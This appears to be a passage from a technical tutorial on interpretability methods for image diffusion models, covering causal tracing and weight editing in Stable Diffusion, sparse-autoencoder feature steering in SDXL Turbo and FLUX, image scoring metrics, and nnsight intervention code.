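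Two runs with a fixed seed can still use different noise, because the generator in the code above advances as the software draws numbers from it. The second run needs a new generator with the same seed. Some samplers also add fresh noise at every step, and that noise must match between runs too.

Using the same starting noise also makes patching easier, because two similar prompts then often produce images with similar layouts. Objects may still be in different positions, so the alignment problem from the maze network remains. An effect should also hold across many seeds, not just one.

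### Tracing a style or an object

Basu and four co-authors adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the corrupted run, they added noise to the vectors of the words they were studying, such as "Van Gogh" in a prompt for a painting. They then restored one layer's clean activations at every denoising step. They used 168 captions about objects, 560 each about styles and colours, and 56 about actions. They left out counting because the model often drew the wrong number of objects even without an intervention.

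Many layers in the U-Net could restore the requested content, but which ones did so depended on the kind of content. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layer in the middle block restored only actions. One of the blocks that restored objects was a convolutional block in the first half of the U-Net. Basu and colleagues conclude that knowledge is distributed across the U-Net, with more of the effective layers in its second half.

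"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for what they restored. Halfway through the clean run, the U-Net's input already contains a rough version of the object, so restoring a layer at every step can copy that version into the corrupted run even if the layer's weights store nothing about the object. One of their tests is consistent with this explanation. When they replaced the whole prompt with noise in all cross-attention layers after the restored block, the object still came back in the examples they show. Restoring the layer at only a few early steps would help separate the two explanations.

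The text encoder gave a much simpler result. Of its 24 layers, only the first self-attention layer restored the content, and only at the last token of the studied words. The encoder runs once per prompt, before denoising starts, so the result can't be due to a partly denoised image.

They built an edit on this finding. It changes one weight matrix, W, in that layer so that the input vector k for one concept produces the output v of another:

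W = (λW′ + Σ v kᵀ)(λI + Σ k kᵀ)⁻¹

W′ is the original matrix, and a larger λ keeps the new matrix closer to it. If the matrices and vectors are single numbers, with W′ = 2, k = 1, v = 5 and λ = 0.5, the new weight is (1 + 5) / 1.5 = 4, two-thirds of the way from 2 to 5.

The edit takes less than a second, about 1,000 times faster than the fine-tuning methods they compared it with. They scored it with CLIP similarity, which measures how well a picture matches a text. When they corrected outdated facts, such as who is president, the pictures' similarity to the wrong answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and similarity to the right answer rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Removing 50 artists' styles at once lowered similarity to the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. The same edit in the encoder's other self-attention layers didn't work.

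The exceptions show that the edit only changes what a name produces, and that the U-Net can still draw the old content. After the researchers removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced it. After they mapped the Eiffel Tower to the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in scenes of Paris.

### Switching features on and off

Surkov and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find directions to change in SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 groups of layers with cross-attention. They chose the four groups whose removal changed the pictures most and trained autoencoders on what each group adds to its input. The training data came from 1.5 million prompts, with 16 × 16 positions for each, and the best autoencoders had 5,120 features per group.

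The autoencoders were trained only on one-step generation, but they also reconstructed activations well in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the ordinary SDXL model over 20 steps. Researchers may therefore not need separate features for each step.

To test the features, the researchers generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". A segmentation model marked the animal in each picture. The researchers then ran the bunny prompt again, adding features from the pig's region and subtracting features from the bunny's. They discarded unsuitable pictures by hand, which left 296 pairs in nine categories of edit.

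Surkov and colleagues measured how closely the edited image matched the new prompt for a given amount of change to the original. Features did better than individual MLP units in every category except deleting an object, where the object often just moved elsewhere. Features also did better than the simpler method of transferring the whole activation, though Surkov and colleagues call that method highly effective too. With many features, the two methods give nearly the same results, so the main advantage of features is being able to transfer less.

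The groups also seem to specialise. The method most often selected features from up.0.1, a group in the second half, for edits of colour, material, background and style, and features from up.0.0 for edits of objects and details. But it selected features by how active they were, so these counts don't measure a group's effect. It rarely selected features from down.2.1, yet removing that group altered the whole composition.

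The effect of an intervention also depends on the step at which it starts. In 25-step runs, starting later preserved more of the original picture, and features in up.0.1 began to work later than those in down.2.1. This fits earlier studies cited by Surkov and colleagues, in which the layout formed first, then the content, then material and style. If an edit to the layout has no effect at step 20, the researcher may have made it too late. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics study this timing by changing the prompt during generation to find when a concept such as age becomes fixed.

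### Scoring a picture

A language model's output includes a logit for "Paris". A picture has no such number, so researchers need another model or a person to score it:

| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | How well the picture matches a text | Anything the text doesn't mention |
| LPIPS | How different two pictures look to a vision network | Whether the difference is the intended one |
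| Classifier | Whether the picture belongs to a category, such as "dog" | Other changes, and damage that leaves the category recognisable |
| Human raters | Whatever the researchers ask about | Anything they don't ask about, and small effects if there are few raters |

CLIP similarity can mislead, as an experiment by Prakash and colleagues shows. They trained an intervention to add spectacles to pictures from SDXL Turbo. For the prompt "A photo of Jack Sparrow", it worked best in the second half of the U-Net. But similarity to the prompt was 0.246 there, compared with 0.321 without any intervention and 0.325 and 0.327 at the two less successful places. The prompt doesn't mention spectacles, so adding them doesn't raise the score. The score may also have fallen because the face looked less like Jack Sparrow's, but we can't tell from a single number. Scoring the picture against "spectacles"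 and "Jack Sparrow" separately would be more informative.

Stable Diffusion's text encoder also comes from CLIP. If CLIP confuses two concepts, the generator and the score may make the same mistake.

Basu and colleagues combined CLIP with human judgement. For ten captions of each kind, people marked which restored layers gave a picture that matched the caption. The researchers then used the lowest average CLIP score among those layers as the threshold for all the other captions. This makes a large experiment practical, but it assumes the threshold also suits captions nobody checked.

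### nnsight's diffusion wrapper

nnsight includes a wrapper for Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which contains most open image generators. The wrapper gives access to the text encoder, the U-Net and the decoder in one trace, and nnsight's loop over generation steps replaces the hand-written counter. If `sd` is a wrapped Stable Diffusion model, the earlier intervention looks roughly like this:

```python
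with sd.generate(prompt, num_inference_steps=50) as tracer:
    for step in tracer.iter[10:20]:
        sd.unet.mid_block.output[1:, :, :4, 4:] += direction[:, None, None]
```

The researcher still has to choose which half of the batch to use, here with `1:`. In a trace with several prompts, NDIF gives each prompt's block of code only its own rows, so the researcher may want to check whether those rows include both halves.

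*Patch Explorer*, by Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, is a graphical interface built on nnsight. The user selects an attention head, a range of steps and an area of the picture, then scales the head's output or replaces it with the output for another prompt. Grabe and colleagues found two cross-attention heads in layer 9 that affect a unicorn's horn. Setting the heads' output to zero removed the horn, and the same heads affected the horns of other animals. They show this in example pictures but don't report how often it works.

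### From U-Nets to diffusion Transformers

Many newer generators no longer use a U-Net. Batra (2026), in the university lecture *Diffusion Models*, teaches the diffusion Transformer as the U-Net's replacement. NVIDIA's guide to training software, also titled *Diffusion Models*, includes the diffusion Transformers FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. U-Net models remain available, and much of the published intervention work still concerns them.

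A diffusion Transformer processes the noisy image in patches, as a vision Transformer does. Its blocks share one width and grid size, so a researcher no longer has to convert positions between resolutions or account for long skip connections. FLUX processes text and image tokens together in joint attention, much as LLaVA does, so it has no separate cross-attention layer where a researcher could change the prompt's influence.

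Surkov and colleagues repeated part of their work on FLUX. They chose layer 18 because its activations were unusually large and removing or patching it changed pictures more than doing so at other layers. They trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on one-step generation, and the features also worked in 4-step and 25-step versions. To get good pictures, however, they added a feature at layer 18 and every later layer. This makes it hard to tell which layer used the feature, but editing a single layer could resolve that.

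*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) looks for the blocks that hold particular knowledge in several diffusion transformers. Fine-tuning only those blocks improved the targeted behaviour and disturbed the rest of the model less, so at least some knowledge seems concentrated enough to target.

The new design keeps the denoising loop, so researchers still have to fix the noise, choose the steps and find a way to score the picture. How guidance works depends on the model. FLUX.1-dev takes the guidance strength as an input and normally needs only one prediction per step, so the batch for a single picture has one row. An edit to rows `1:`, as in the nnsight code, would then select nothing, so it would have no effect and raise no error.
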